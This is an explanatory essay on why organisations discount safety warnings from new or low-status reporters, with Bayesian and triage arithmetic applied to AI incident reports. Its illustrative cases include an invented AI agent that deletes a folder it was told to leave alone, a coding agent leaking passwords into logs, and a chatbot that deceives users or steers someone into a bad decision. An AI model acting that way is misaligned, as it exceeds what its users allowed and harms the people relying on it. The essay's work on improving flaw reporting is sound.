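# How organisations weigh safety warnings from new or low-status reporters, and what this means for AI incident reports

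## What does it mean to discount a warning because of its source?

Discounting a safety warning means giving it less weight because of who or what sent it. Hospitals, railways and software companies all do this to some degree. They tend to receive more warnings than they can look into, and the source is one of the few things a recipient knows before checking the facts. Discounting often works well, since some sources are unreliable. It fails when a junior nurse or an unknown researcher has seen something that the usual sources missed. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that neglect of outside complaints was among the causes the disasters had in common.

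Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now receive such warnings about their own products, and they need them. In *FLARE-AI*, a survey of twelve systems for reporting problems with AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems themselves, especially when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. In this field, a flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets an AI system break a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident report is a message that a system has caused harm, broken a rule or behaved in a way that could lead to harm. The reporter may be a person, a team or a piece of software.

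A low-status reporter is one whose word carries little weight with the recipient because of their rank, tenure, group membership or lack of a track record. The opposite is an established channel, such as a standing safety team, a standard metric or a contractor the company has used for years. Discounting a warning is unwarranted when the recipient gives it less weight than the source's accuracy and the report's evidence justify. The outcome alone can't show whether the discounting was warranted. Even a recipient who weighs everything correctly will sometimes disbelieve a true report, because some true reports arrive with poor evidence from sources that are usually wrong.

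### One report, from first sight to action

In an invented case, a bookkeeper asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to tidy her firm's accounts, and she notices that it has deleted a folder she had told it to leave alone. Her status hardly affects whether she notices the problem, although if she thinks she is bad with computers, she may assume the loss was her own mistake. To report it, she then has to find out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know of the existing reporting routes, particularly those of the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A bookkeeper is unlikely to know more about these routes than those researchers did.

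If her report arrives, somebody first triages it, deciding whether anyone will look at it, who, and how soon. Her standing can matter most at this stage, because the recipient has little to go on besides her name and her account.

The bookkeeper's standing can still affect how thoroughly an engineer checks her report, though it shouldn't. The engineer gives the agent a similar task and watches what it does. But an AI system can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single run without a deletion is weak evidence against her report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a system's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. The bookkeeper saw one deletion and has no statistics. An engineer who trusts her may try ten more times, while one who doesn't may close the case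 after the first run.

When staff escalate the report to someone with the authority to act, the reporter's standing matters again, through the way they describe her. A manager who reads "a customer claims" will probably react differently from one who reads "the safety team found". It also matters who vouches for a report, as with the bug report to an AI company that progressed only after personal contacts stepped in. The last stage is action, which means fixing the flaw, warning other customers or withdrawing the product. By then the company has either confirmed the flaw or not, and who first saw it should make no difference.

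Small discounts compound over these stages. Suppose a stranger's report is 80 per cent as likely as an equally good report from the safety team to get through each of triage, checking and escalation. It then reaches the person who can act about half as often (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even though each decision along the way may look reasonable.

### Silence, disbelief and inaction

An accurate warning can fail because nobody voices it, because the recipient doesn't believe it, or because the recipient believes it but does nothing. Discounting covers the second failure and cases between the second and third, such as when the recipient half believes the warning and doesn't act. A company that mistakes one failure for another will choose the wrong remedy. For example, a hotline helps people who are afraid to speak, but it does little for people whose manager has already dismissed their warning.

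For some time, research on health care concentrated on why staff keep quiet and overlooked the warnings that organisations ignored, according to Jones and Kelly's *Deafening silence?* (2014). Several public inquiries in the United Kingdom had noted that employees of failing organisations tried to raise concerns, often over a long period, and were ignored. In a second article, in *Sociology of Health & Illness*, Jones and Kelly (2014) discuss a survey of Irish hospitals in which the researchers diagnosed a "culture of silence", although 70 per cent of those who had observed poor care said they had reported it. Jones and Kelly interpret this figure as closer to a "deaf effect", in which staff raise concerns and managers disregard them. The figure is evidence against silence as the main problem in those hospitals, but it does not show whether managers doubted the reports or accepted them and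 failed to act.

*Deafening silence?* proposes that staff speak up more where managers listen, and that an organisation that disregards concerns will eventually stop receiving any. In *Whistleblowing Need not Occur if Internal Voices Are Heard*, Cleary and Doyle therefore shift the demand for courage from the person raising a concern to the person receiving it, and call this "hearer courage".

It can be hard to tell whether an organisation disbelieved a warning or believed it and did nothing. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes how problems build up when people filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them as warnings, so that nobody acts on them. To an outsider, a report that a manager doubted looks the same as one that he found too expensive to act on, because both were closed without action. Even the manager may not know which it was, since the expense gives him a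 motive to doubt the report. The source made the difference if the company would have acted on the same evidence from an established channel, such as its safety team. If it would have shelved the safety team's report as well, a fairer hearing for outsiders would not have changed the outcome. Case files seldom contain that comparison, but an experimenter can create it by sending the same message under different names.

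### What gives a reporter low standing

Rank is perhaps the weakest reason to doubt a warning. It determines who can make decisions, but has little to do with what each person has seen. The junior engineer who ran a test may be the only person who has read its output. Short tenure is a somewhat better reason, because a newcomer may not know what is normal for the system, though they have also had less time to get used to things that should not be normal.

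Outsiders lack the facts that a company keeps to itself, but they are independent of it. Longpre and colleagues count this independence among the benefits of outside reports, along with a wider range of subject knowledge and new ways of looking for flaws.

The recipient of an anonymous report cannot look up the reporter's record or ask the reporter questions, but the second problem is avoidable. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer an interface that lets reporters stay anonymous while corresponding with the company as it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies provide only a plain email address, which does not support this. Three of the twelve reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey allow anonymous reports.

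Having no record is different from having a bad one, though a busy recipient can easily confuse the two. A first-time reporter has given the recipient no reason to think them either careless or careful.

The least obvious kind of low standing is that of the evidence itself. In *Epistemic Injustice in Incident Investigations*, Kok, de Kam and colleagues (2022) studied how Dutch health-care organisations investigate serious incidents, usually through root cause analysis, a structured search for causes and effects. They argue that such procedures favour certain forms of evidence and ways of presenting it, so people whose accounts do not fit the structure are likely to lose out. An AI company whose staff compare test scores all day may have the same difficulty with a forty-page conversation in which a chatbot slowly talks someone into a bad decision, because that evidence, though accurate and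 specific, is not a score.

A reporter can be an expert and still have low standing. In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) imagines an ethicist who mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medic because he works in a medical department and the web lists him under medical sciences. When he gives a firm opinion on a debate in their field, she gives it less weight than she would give a colleague's. A pharmacist who writes to an AI company about a chatbot's dangerous advice on doses is in much the same position. She knows more about doses than anyone who will read her message, but the company's records list her as a customer.

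### Who reports on AI systems

Users are the largest group. Longpre and colleagues say that billions of people use general-purpose AI. Users see what the system does in real use and what happens after somebody follows its advice or loses a file, but they cannot see its internal workings. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where the person was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name, but for the other details they provide only an open text box or nothing at all. Some user reports will therefore lack detail because of the form.

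Outside researchers work more methodically. Longpre and Appel place evaluators on a scale of independence, from in-house teams to contracted teams to researchers who have no contract with the developer. Researchers without a contract can try the same attack on several companies' systems, which is valuable because similar systems often share flaws. They generally have no access to unreleased models or internal logs, and often cannot tell whether the company already knows about a flaw. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" can also deter them from looking.

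A red team consists of people or software assigned to find a system's failures by trying to cause them. A newly formed red team may sit inside the company or work under contract, so it can have access that an independent researcher lacks, and it may try attacks that the standing team has not thought of. But it has no confirmation rate (the share of a source's checked reports that prove correct), and the recipient has no experience of how it grades severity. Its findings also leave open whether ordinary users would ever encounter the same failures, even those that a determined attacker can produce in an afternoon.

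Staff know things that no outsider could, for example that a team skipped a test before a launch or that an odd result disappeared from a summary. But each of them mainly knows one part of the work and may rarely see a stranger use the product. They also depend on the recipient of their warning for their pay, which affects whether they speak up at all.

A monitor is software that checks an AI system's activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can cover far more activity than people could read, but it cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in that activity, including most harm that happens later and elsewhere. It may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that its makers did not foresee. It raises so many alerts that its makers can measure its confirmation rate, which makes it easier to judge in that respect than a user who writes once and has no rate to measure.

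An AI agent that deals with another firm's agent might be the first to encounter that agent's misbehaviour, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing reporting programmes collect information only from humans. The paper also notes that attackers could abuse a reporting system, for instance to distract regulators from real incidents, which is a reason for caution about opening these programmes further.

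### Prejudice and a poor record

Testimonial injustice, the term used in Fricker's chapter, is the best-known name for one way that discounting goes wrong. It occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they otherwise would. Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom a white jury convicts although his lawyer has shown that he could not have caused his accuser's injuries. Fricker argues that hearers have to rely on generalisations about kinds of speaker, and that this can be entirely proper. In her view, their duty is to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

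A reporter's poor record is evidence about how much weight to give their next report. If 36 of their last 40 reports were false alarms (reports of problems that did not exist), a recipient who gives the next one little weight for that reason does the reporter no injustice in Fricker's sense. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) describes prejudice as a failure to respond properly to evidence, which suggests a way to distinguish prejudice from reliance on the record. If the reporter's next ten reports all prove correct, a recipient who was relying on the record will start to take the reporter more seriously, while a prejudiced recipient will find reasons to dismiss those ten reports.

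Much unwarranted discounting probably involves no prejudice. A triage team that treats first-time reporters as usually wrong, without ever counting how often they are, is being careless. Fricker considers a version of the story in which the ethicist bungles her web search, and concludes that a stupid mistake without ethical fault is not testimonial injustice. The distinction may matter a great deal to the person wronged, but it makes no difference to the users of a system with a dangerous flaw, because the flaw remains either way. Showing the team how often first-time reporters are wrong should correct carelessness, but it may not overcome prejudice.

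Fricker's example of a scientific journal whose referees have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method is closer to the situation of AI companies than the jury example. She counts this as testimonial injustice, but calls it "incidental" because it stays within one setting, whereas racial prejudice follows its victims into other parts of their lives. An engineer who dismisses every report that rests on screenshots, whatever later checks find, would be committing the same kind of injustice. The concept fits an ignored monitor less well, because Fricker is describing a wrong done to a person as someone who knows things, though the company still loses the information.

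One of her points does not carry over to triage, where reporters compete for engineers' limited time. She argues that credibility is not generally scarce, so speakers do not have to compete for a fair share of it. But a company could give a thousand reporters exactly the credence they deserve and still have time to check only fifty of them. Time spent on a trusted but mistaken channel is then unavailable for checking a stranger's report.

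Kok and colleagues drew on 73 interviews with professionals, managers, investigators and inspectors to show how the concept applies to safety investigations. Earlier research they cite found that health-care staff often regard patients as unreliable commentators on care, and that when patients and professionals in Dutch hospitals gave conflicting accounts of an incident, the professionals' account prevailed. Neither finding establishes that the patients were right, and Kok and colleagues say they are not ruling on particular claims. Judging a discount unwarranted requires knowing how accurate the source was and how much weight that accuracy deserved. Fricker offers no formula for that weight and writes that judgements of credibility are "governed by no precise science".

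## How much less should a report from an untested source count?

Judging credibility may be no precise science, but probability theory does offer a formula for how far a report should change the recipient's mind. It needs two numbers about the source. The hit rate is the chance that the source sends this report if the flaw exists, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it sends the same report if the flaw doesn't exist. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which goes into Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

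posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the flaw seemed before the report, and the posterior odds are how likely it should seem afterwards. Odds of 1 to 99 are a probability of 1 per cent.

Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its coding agent copies passwords into log files. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.) Its safety team, an established source, has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so its likelihood ratio is 16. If the team reports the flaw, the odds rise to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 per cent. A new source with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 has a ratio of only 3, so its report would raise the probability to about 3 per cent. The company is right to give the new source's report much less weight, but it should still give it some, because the flaw is now about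 three times as likely as before.

Few companies know these rates for any source. They can more easily measure the confirmation rate, as the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, do for their security reports. But a confirmation rate depends on how common flaws are as well as on the reporter's accuracy. In the example, the safety team raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the cases without a flaw, but 86 per cent of its reports are wrong because flaws are rare. If one case in ten had a flaw, 64 per cent of the team's reports would be right, with no change in its skill. A tester who works on the company's most robust product can therefore have a worse record than an equally careful tester who works on a hastily built prototype.

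The safety team's silence is also evidence, provided the team looked for the flaw. The team misses a real flaw 20 per cent of the time and correctly stays silent 95 per cent of the time when there is none, so its silence has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying this by the newcomer's ratio of 3 gives 0.63, which puts the probability of a flaw slightly below the 1 per cent it started from. A manager who says "our own people would have found it" is relying on this reasoning, which holds only if the team ran a test that could have found the flaw. If nobody on the team examined the log files, its silence about them has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability.

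### Skill and caution

A source's two rates depend on how well it can tell a flaw from a harmless oddity and on how sure it needs to be before it reports. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. In its simplest version, everything a reporter looks at leaves an impression of some strength, and real flaws leave stronger impressions on average. The reporter files a report when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off.

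The ratio of a source's hit rate to its false-alarm rate depends on how readily it reports, even if its ability to spot flaws stays the same. The new source has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 3. This example assumes that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If the source becomes more cautious and its false-alarm rate falls to 0.05, its hit rate drops to about 0.29 and its ratio rises to nearly 6. If it reports more readily and its false-alarm rate rises to 0.4, it catches 80 per cent of flaws but its ratio falls to 2.

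So a company that scolds people for false alarms will receive fewer but more convincing reports. In this example, it would learn of 29 out of every 100 flaws instead of 60. It is probably better to ask reporters how sure they are, since the company can then give hesitant reports less weight without losing them.

### When several reports agree

If three new sources independently report the password flaw, their reports have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The probability of the flaw rises to about 21 per cent, higher than after a report from the safety team. The reports are independent if, both when the flaw exists and when it doesn't, one source's report doesn't change the chance of another's.

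This fails if all three reporters ran the same scanning tool. The company has then received one observation three times, so the ratio is still 3 and the probability about 3 per cent. The same applies to a rumour, such as when forty people report a problem they have seen only in a screenshot on social media. Reporters who ask the same AI model to look for flaws may also share its mistakes, even if they don't know each other.

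Even a one-in-ten chance that the three reports go back to a single observation lowers the combined ratio from 27 to about 9, and the probability from 21 to about 9 per cent. A triage team can often find out whether the reports share a source by asking each reporter how they found the problem and what tools they used.

Repeated reports from the same source also have some value. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) works this out for scientific instruments, but the mathematics also applies to people. In the paper's model, a source is either fully reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth, and the recipient doesn't know which. The new source in the example fits this model if it has a 40 per cent chance of being reliable and, if it is a randomiser, reports a problem a third of the time. That gives a hit rate of 0.4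 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

If this source retests for the flaw and reports it again, the ratio rises from 3 to 7. A report from a second, independent source of the same kind would have raised it to 9. A second source usually adds more than a repeated report, but Bovens and Hartmann show that it doesn't always. If randomisers report a problem only a tenth of the time, two positive reports from one source are very unlikely to be chance. The ratio is then about 68 for one source reporting twice and about 59 for two sources reporting once each. The repeated report helps more because it gives the recipient more reason to trust that source.

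Further positive reports can even lower the recipient's confidence. Suppose an outside tester claims that a model deceives its users and sends one supposed sign of deception after another. Confidence can fall if the recipient already doubted the tester's reliability, unreliable testers find fault with nearly everything, and each sign is only weak evidence of deception. The second report then mainly suggests that this tester finds fault with everything. Bovens and Hartmann found this effect only where a single source reports on different consequences of a hypothesis. In their model, a second positive report on the same consequence always raises confidence. A triage team that is tired of a prolific reporter should therefore check whether the reports concern one problem or many.

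### When an unlikely report is worth checking

A recipient can think a report is probably wrong and still have good reason to check it. Checking makes sense when the probability of the flaw, multiplied by the loss that checking could avoid, exceeds the cost of the check. If the probability is 5 per cent, the avoidable loss is $1,000,000 and the check costs $2,000, the expected benefit is $50,000, or 25 times the cost. At that loss and cost, the company should check any report with a probability above 0.2 per cent. The newcomer's report about passwords, at 3 per cent, is well above that threshold if the same loss and cost apply.

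With these stakes, the source's standing affects the decision only when the flaw was very unlikely before the report. If the prior probability is 1 in 2,000, a report from the safety team raises it to about 0.8 per cent, which justifies a check, but a report from the new source raises it to only 0.15 per cent, which is too low to justify one. At a prior of 1 in 100, either report justifies spending $2,000 on a check, and the new source's lack of a track record is a poor reason not to.

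The avoidable loss is often smaller than the total loss because it excludes harm that has already happened. It is smaller still if the check is likely to miss the flaw. Checking avoids no loss if the company would keep selling the product whatever the engineers found.

### Limited staff

The rule assumes that somebody is free to do the checking. With more worthwhile reports than hours, the company should rank them by the expected loss avoided per hour of work. An illustrative queue might look like this:

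| Report from | Probability | Avoidable loss | Hours to check | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New red team | 3% | $1,000,000 | 8 | $3,750 |
| Single user | 2% | $50,000 | 0.5 | $2,000 |
| Safety team | 14% | $100,000 | 10 | $1,400 |
| Three independent outsiders | 21% | $200,000 | 40 | $1,050 |

If a team starts with the report most likely to be right, the one from the three outsiders, checking it takes the whole 40-hour week and avoids an expected loss of $42,000. If the team follows the table's order instead, it deals with the other three reports in 18.5 hours, avoids an expected loss of $45,000, and has about half the week left. The single user's report is the least likely of the four to be right, but it ranks second because it takes only half an hour to check. The ranking is only approximate when one job would fill most of the week, because the remaining hours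 may go unused.

Social media companies face a far larger version of this problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 human reviewers. In their model, software guesses how harmful each post is and sends it to a reviewer if the expected loss from relying on the guess exceeds the delay that the review would cause for other posts. The software estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a longer queue raises the expected loss needed to trigger a review. They show that fixed cut-offs, which are common in practice, can waste reviewers' time because they ignore the length of the queue.

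Lykouris and Weng also point out that a kind of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve human review more than one that is predictably mediocre, so a borderline average is not the best sign that a case needs review. Reports from strangers probably resemble the first kind of post. However, their model assumes that a human reviewer always discovers the truth, and an engineer trying to reproduce what an AI agent did may not.

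### Learning from a short record

The hardest number to obtain is the reliability of someone who has written two or three times. A common approach is to start from the average for reporters of that kind and adjust it as checks come in. The beta distribution, a curve that describes uncertainty about a proportion, makes this simple. Its two parameters act like imaginary past results. Beta(1,19) stands for 1 confirmed report and 19 unconfirmed ones, an average of 5 per cent. The estimate for an individual reporter is then:

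(imaginary confirmed + real confirmed) / (imaginary total + real total checked)

Beta(0.1,1.9) also averages 5 per cent, but its imaginary record amounts to 2 reports instead of 20. If engineers have checked three reports from one person and confirmed all three, Beta(1,19) gives an estimate of 4 / 23, or about 17 per cent, while Beta(0.1,1.9) gives 3.1 / 5, or 62 per cent. The estimates differ only because the imaginary records differ in size.

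The difference lies in how much reporters of that kind vary. Under Beta(1,19) they are much alike, and only about two in a million are right more than half the time, so three confirmed reports out of three are mostly luck. Under Beta(0.1,1.9), about two-thirds of reporters are right less than once in a hundred reports, while about one in 44 is right more than half the time. A reporter with three confirmed reports out of three is almost certainly not among those two-thirds. A company that receives many worthless reports and a few excellent ones from strangers should therefore revise its opinion of each stranger quickly, and it will do badly if it treats them all as average.

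A company can find out which distribution fits its reporters by measuring how often people whose first report proved correct are also right in their second. The share would be about 10 per cent under Beta(1,19) and about 37 per cent under Beta(0.1,1.9). This works only if the company checks those second reports, which is a good reason to check them.

Checking a first report can also be worthwhile because it helps the company judge later reports from the same person. Suppose that a correct report from a stranger lets the company avoid a loss of $20,000 on average, and that each check costs $2,000. If a first report has a 5 per cent chance of being right, checking it is worth only $1,000 before costs, so the company expects to lose $1,000 on that check. But in the varied group, confirming the report would raise the estimate for that person's next one to 37 per cent, making each later check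 worth about $5,300 after costs. If the person is likely to send ten more reports, a 5 per cent chance of that benefit is worth about $2,700, which more than covers the expected loss on the first check. In the uniform group, the second report would not quite be worth checking even if the first were confirmed.

The company can start building a new source's record before any real reports arrive. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, in which a scientist tries out a doubtful method on cases with known answers, such as artefacts with dates chiselled into them. An AI company could give a new red team two known flaws and two harmless oddities, without saying which are which. If the new source from the earlier example sorts all four correctly, the chance that it is reliable rises from 40 to 93 per cent in their model. Its report about the passwords would then be worth about 30 per cent instead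 of 3. That is surely too generous, because real testers are seldom either perfect or random, and someone who recognises familiar flaws may be poor at judging new ones. But running four test cases takes little effort compared with the harm of treating a good team as an unknown one for years.

### The feedback trap

All of this learning depends on checking reports. Suppose a triage team ranks first-time reporters low and never checks their reports. A year later it has no confirmed reports from first-time reporters, so the low ranking looks right. If its database also records unchecked reports as unconfirmed, those records will look like evidence for the ranking.

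Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a decision system with data that the same system produced. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the real example of child maltreatment hotlines, where staff learn the outcome only for the calls they screen in. In simulations with this restriction, models that learned from outcomes performed worse, but a model that learned to imitate the screeners' decisions was unaffected because every decision is on record. A model that imitates screeners can also copy their mistakes, so any AI company that trains a triage model on its staff's past choices runs the same risk.

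*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why more data of the same sort may not help. Its main example is a bank that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the bank's first rule rejects a group of people who would be good customers. Its records then contain nobody from that group, so when the bank uses them to look for a better rule, one that still rejects the group scores as well as any other. The bank can go on learning from such records indefinitely without discovering its mistake. Kilbertus and colleagues found that the bank can improve if its rule accepts some people at random.

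An improbable warning makes the trap worse. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a recipient who hears something unlikely should also lower their opinion of the source. If the new source from the example could report a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of existing, 1,000 such cases would produce, on average, 4 correct reports from reliable sources and 200 reports from randomisers. So the report alone reduces the chance that the source is reliable from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. If somebody checks and finds the flaw, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Without a check, the recipient will tend to think less of the reporter for giving an unexpected warning, and will listen less next time. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported the model's account of how trust in a source changes, which suggests that people reason somewhat like this.

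The simplest solution is to check a random share of the low-ranked reports. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends this for AI systems in which a fast component decides what a slower one carries out. The share has to be known, and it must not depend on the scores that led to the low ranking. If engineers choose the low-ranked reports that look interesting, they bring back the judgement they were supposed to test. Adding randomness among the reports that passed triage doesn't help either, because it reveals nothing about the reports that didn't pass.

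Suppose a company receives 1,000 low-ranked reports a month and checks a random 5 per cent. After a year it has checked 600, and if it has confirmed 12, it can estimate that about 2 per cent of all the low-ranked reports are correct. Each confirmed report represents twenty, so there were roughly 240 correct warnings that year, most of which nobody checked. The company can then decide whether that is tolerable. Random checks correct the estimate for the whole group but reveal much less about individuals, since someone who sends three reports has only a 14 per cent chance of having any of them checked. Following up a confirmed first report is a better way to find the good reporters.

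How much staff time should go to reviewing posts in order to improve later decisions is open to dispute. Lykouris and Weng argue against reserving a fixed share of staff for this, because the number of incoming posts fluctuates and the reserved time can be wasted. Their system instead keeps one place at the front of the queue for a post whose review would help with later decisions. This is probably more efficient when the software estimates its own uncertainty well. A triage team that doesn't trust its ranking has more reason to prefer a random sample.

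An organisation may also have reason to give up on a source. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) studies a decision-maker who keeps the same kind of beta record but adds to it only after accepting a case. The best policy is lenient early on, when a single success can still noticeably change the estimate, and becomes stricter as the record grows. If the decision-maker values present results more than future ones, it can be best to stop accepting cases for good, even though this may permanently exclude a good source. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting another case. Wei assumes that the source's quality never changes, but a reporter may learn or get a better tool, which strengthens the case for an occasional further check.

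### Evidence instead of trust

If a reporter supplies a way to reproduce the problem, the recipient has much less need to judge the reporter's reliability. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source reports on something testable, and the test result bears on a larger hypothesis. Once the recipient knows the test result, neither the report nor the source's reliability adds any information about the hypothesis. For example, if an engineer enters a prompt that a stranger sent and the agent prints a password, the engineer has confirmed the problem without needing to know who the stranger is.

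As with the bookkeeper's deleted folder, one run may not settle the matter. Suppose the password flaw, if it exists, shows up in one run out of five, and that the same output would otherwise occur once in a thousand runs. After the newcomer's report, the probability of a flaw was 3 per cent. A single run that shows the password raises it to about 86 per cent. A single clean run lowers it only to about 2.4 per cent, which gives an engineer little reason to close the case. Ten clean runs lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

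Reproducible evidence also lowers the cost of checking a report. If it cuts that cost from $2,000 to $50, and $1,000,000 is at stake, the company should check any report with more than a 0.005 per cent chance of being true. Hardly any reporter is so unreliable that their report falls below that.

Many accurate warnings don't include steps for reproducing the problem. For example, an agent may have deleted a folder because of an unusual combination of files that no longer exists. Details can still make such a report more credible if the company can verify them. A mistaken or dishonest reporter would have trouble guessing the exact time of the deletion and the agent's last message, and the company may be able to compare both with its own logs. Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* treats source reliability as part of a Bayesian account of how strong an argument is.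 In such an account, strong content can make up for a doubtful source.

Even when the engineer sees the failure, the company still has to trust the tester to some extent. The tester may have tried ten thousand prompts and sent the only one that caused the failure. The company can ask how many attempts it took, but unless its own logs contain them, it will usually have to take the tester's word.

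## Do people discount low-status reporters more than their accuracy justifies?

People probably do discount low-status reporters more than their accuracy justifies, at least in some settings, but few studies can show it directly. Most studies of status at work measure how much weight people's words received, but not whether their accuracy justified it. If supervisors give little weight to what part-time staff say, the supervisors may be prejudiced, or the part-timers may know less about the business.

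Experiments on advice can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported that people who could revise an estimate after seeing someone else's gave the other person's estimate less weight than their own. How much accuracy they lose by doing this depends on how heavily they discount the other estimate. If two people are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by 29 per cent. Giving the other person's estimate a weight of only 30 per cent still reduces it by 24 per cent, while ignoring that estimate doesn't reduce it at all.

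A mild discount can do more damage in triage, because a company either checks a report or doesn't. With the earlier threshold of 0.2 per cent, a report that deserves a probability of 0.25 per cent goes unchecked if a sceptical engineer gives it 0.15 per cent.

People in advice experiments favour their own opinion even when the adviser isn't low-status. An engineer who has just tested a product and found nothing wrong would probably give too little weight to a warning from the safety team, as well as to one from a stranger. The stranger's status accounts only for how much more the engineer discounts the stranger's warning than the safety team's.

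### The same message from different people

Another way to isolate the effect of standing is to keep the message the same and vary only facts about the sender that have little to do with accuracy. Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2022), in *Does Status Equal Substance?*, did this with 170 auditors from four Dutch firms. Each auditor assessed the discount rate a client had used to value its investment properties. The client wanted 4.7 per cent, which was below the industry leaders' rates and made the properties look more valuable. The auditors then read a memo from a valuation specialist at their own firm.

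Some auditors learned nothing remarkable about the specialist. Others read that the specialist sat on the board of a well-known charity, attended events with national politicians, was very self-confident and usually spoke first in groups. Gold and colleagues chose these details after surveying 53 other auditors, who considered them much better signs of status than of competence.

The auditors rated the high-status specialist as more competent (by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics) and considerably more influential (by roughly 0.8). Status also affected how they responded to a warning. When the specialist objected to the client's rate and gave good reasons, auditors who had read the flattering details put the most reasonable rate 0.22 percentage points higher than those who hadn't, although both groups read the same memo. Using the case's figures, that difference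 would lower the value of the properties by about 5 per cent.

Most of this effect came from the less experienced auditors. The specialist's status changed the rate by 0.40 points among auditors below manager, compared with 0.03 among managers and partners. Gold and colleagues note that the lower ranks usually do the work on such estimates and assess the specialists. An AI company that assigns triage of incident reports to junior staff may have the same problem.

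The experiment did not measure accuracy because the case had no official right answer, although the evidence suggested that the client's rate was too low. But auditors considered a seat on a charity board a poor sign of competence, so it is hard to see what could justify the extra weight. The effect on the rate was only modestly significant, on a one-sided test. The experiment also compared a high-status specialist with an ordinary one, so it shows a bonus for high status but not necessarily a penalty for low status. But when two reports compete for an engineer's time, a bonus for one has much the same effect as a penalty for the other.

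Gold and colleagues expected auditors to overlook gaps in a specialist's work when the specialist had high status, but they found no sign of this. In another version of the experiment, which tested the idea, the specialist agreed with the client without doing an independent analysis or explaining some odd adjustments in the client's model. In a second experiment, 41 auditors saw the specialist's conclusion before the thin report, and they rated the high-status specialist less credible than the ordinary one (5.1 versus 5.9). In a further experiment with 42 auditors, an irrelevant doctorate in electrical engineering reduced credibility only for the high-status specialist.

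So an established source may lose more than an unknown one when its work is visibly bad. But status can still matter when recipients can see the evidence. The specialist who objected to the client's rate gave strong reasons, and status still affected how far the auditors followed them.

People also tend to take criticism of their group more defensively from an outsider than from a member. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) describes three experiments on this "intergroup sensitivity effect". *Group-Directed Criticisms and Recommendations for Change* (Hornsey and four colleagues, 2007) reports that newcomers arouse more resistance than old-timers when they criticise a group.

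Work of this kind shows that people's responses to criticism depend partly on who makes it. But we can learn little from it about accuracy, because a general criticism of a country or a profession usually can't be checked against an agreed answer. People can also be defensive about a criticism and still believe it. An engineer, for example, can resent a stranger's report and still reproduce the flaw it describes.

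### What supervisors notice

*Who Gets Credit for Input?* (Howell, Harrison and colleagues, 2015), the best-known field study of the question, studied 693 employees in 89 units of credit unions (customer-owned banks). Employees reported how often they spoke up, and supervisors rated how often each employee did so and how valuable the contributions were. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to full-time staff, members of the ethnic majority and people who were central in the office's informal networks.

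They also gave more credit to people who had been there for at least a year, according to Brooks in *You're Speaking Up. Why Isn't Your Boss Listening?*, an article from the University of Texas business school. The FINANCIAL's *Your Boss Probably Can't Hear You When You Speak* puts the gap at half a point on the rating of value, both between white and non-white staff and between longer-serving staff and new hires. A year later, employees who had received less credit for their input also had lower performance ratings.

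Howell and colleagues did not have an independent measure of the quality of employees' ideas. Brooks writes that the gap does not arise because some workers have better ideas, but neither how often people speak up nor a supervisor's opinion can establish that. A difference in quality is plausible for some groups, since part-timers see less of the business and new hires may suggest something the office tried last year. There is much less reason to expect white employees to have better ideas about running a credit union. The gap for ethnicity was as large as the gap for tenure, so at least part of the discounting was probably unwarranted.

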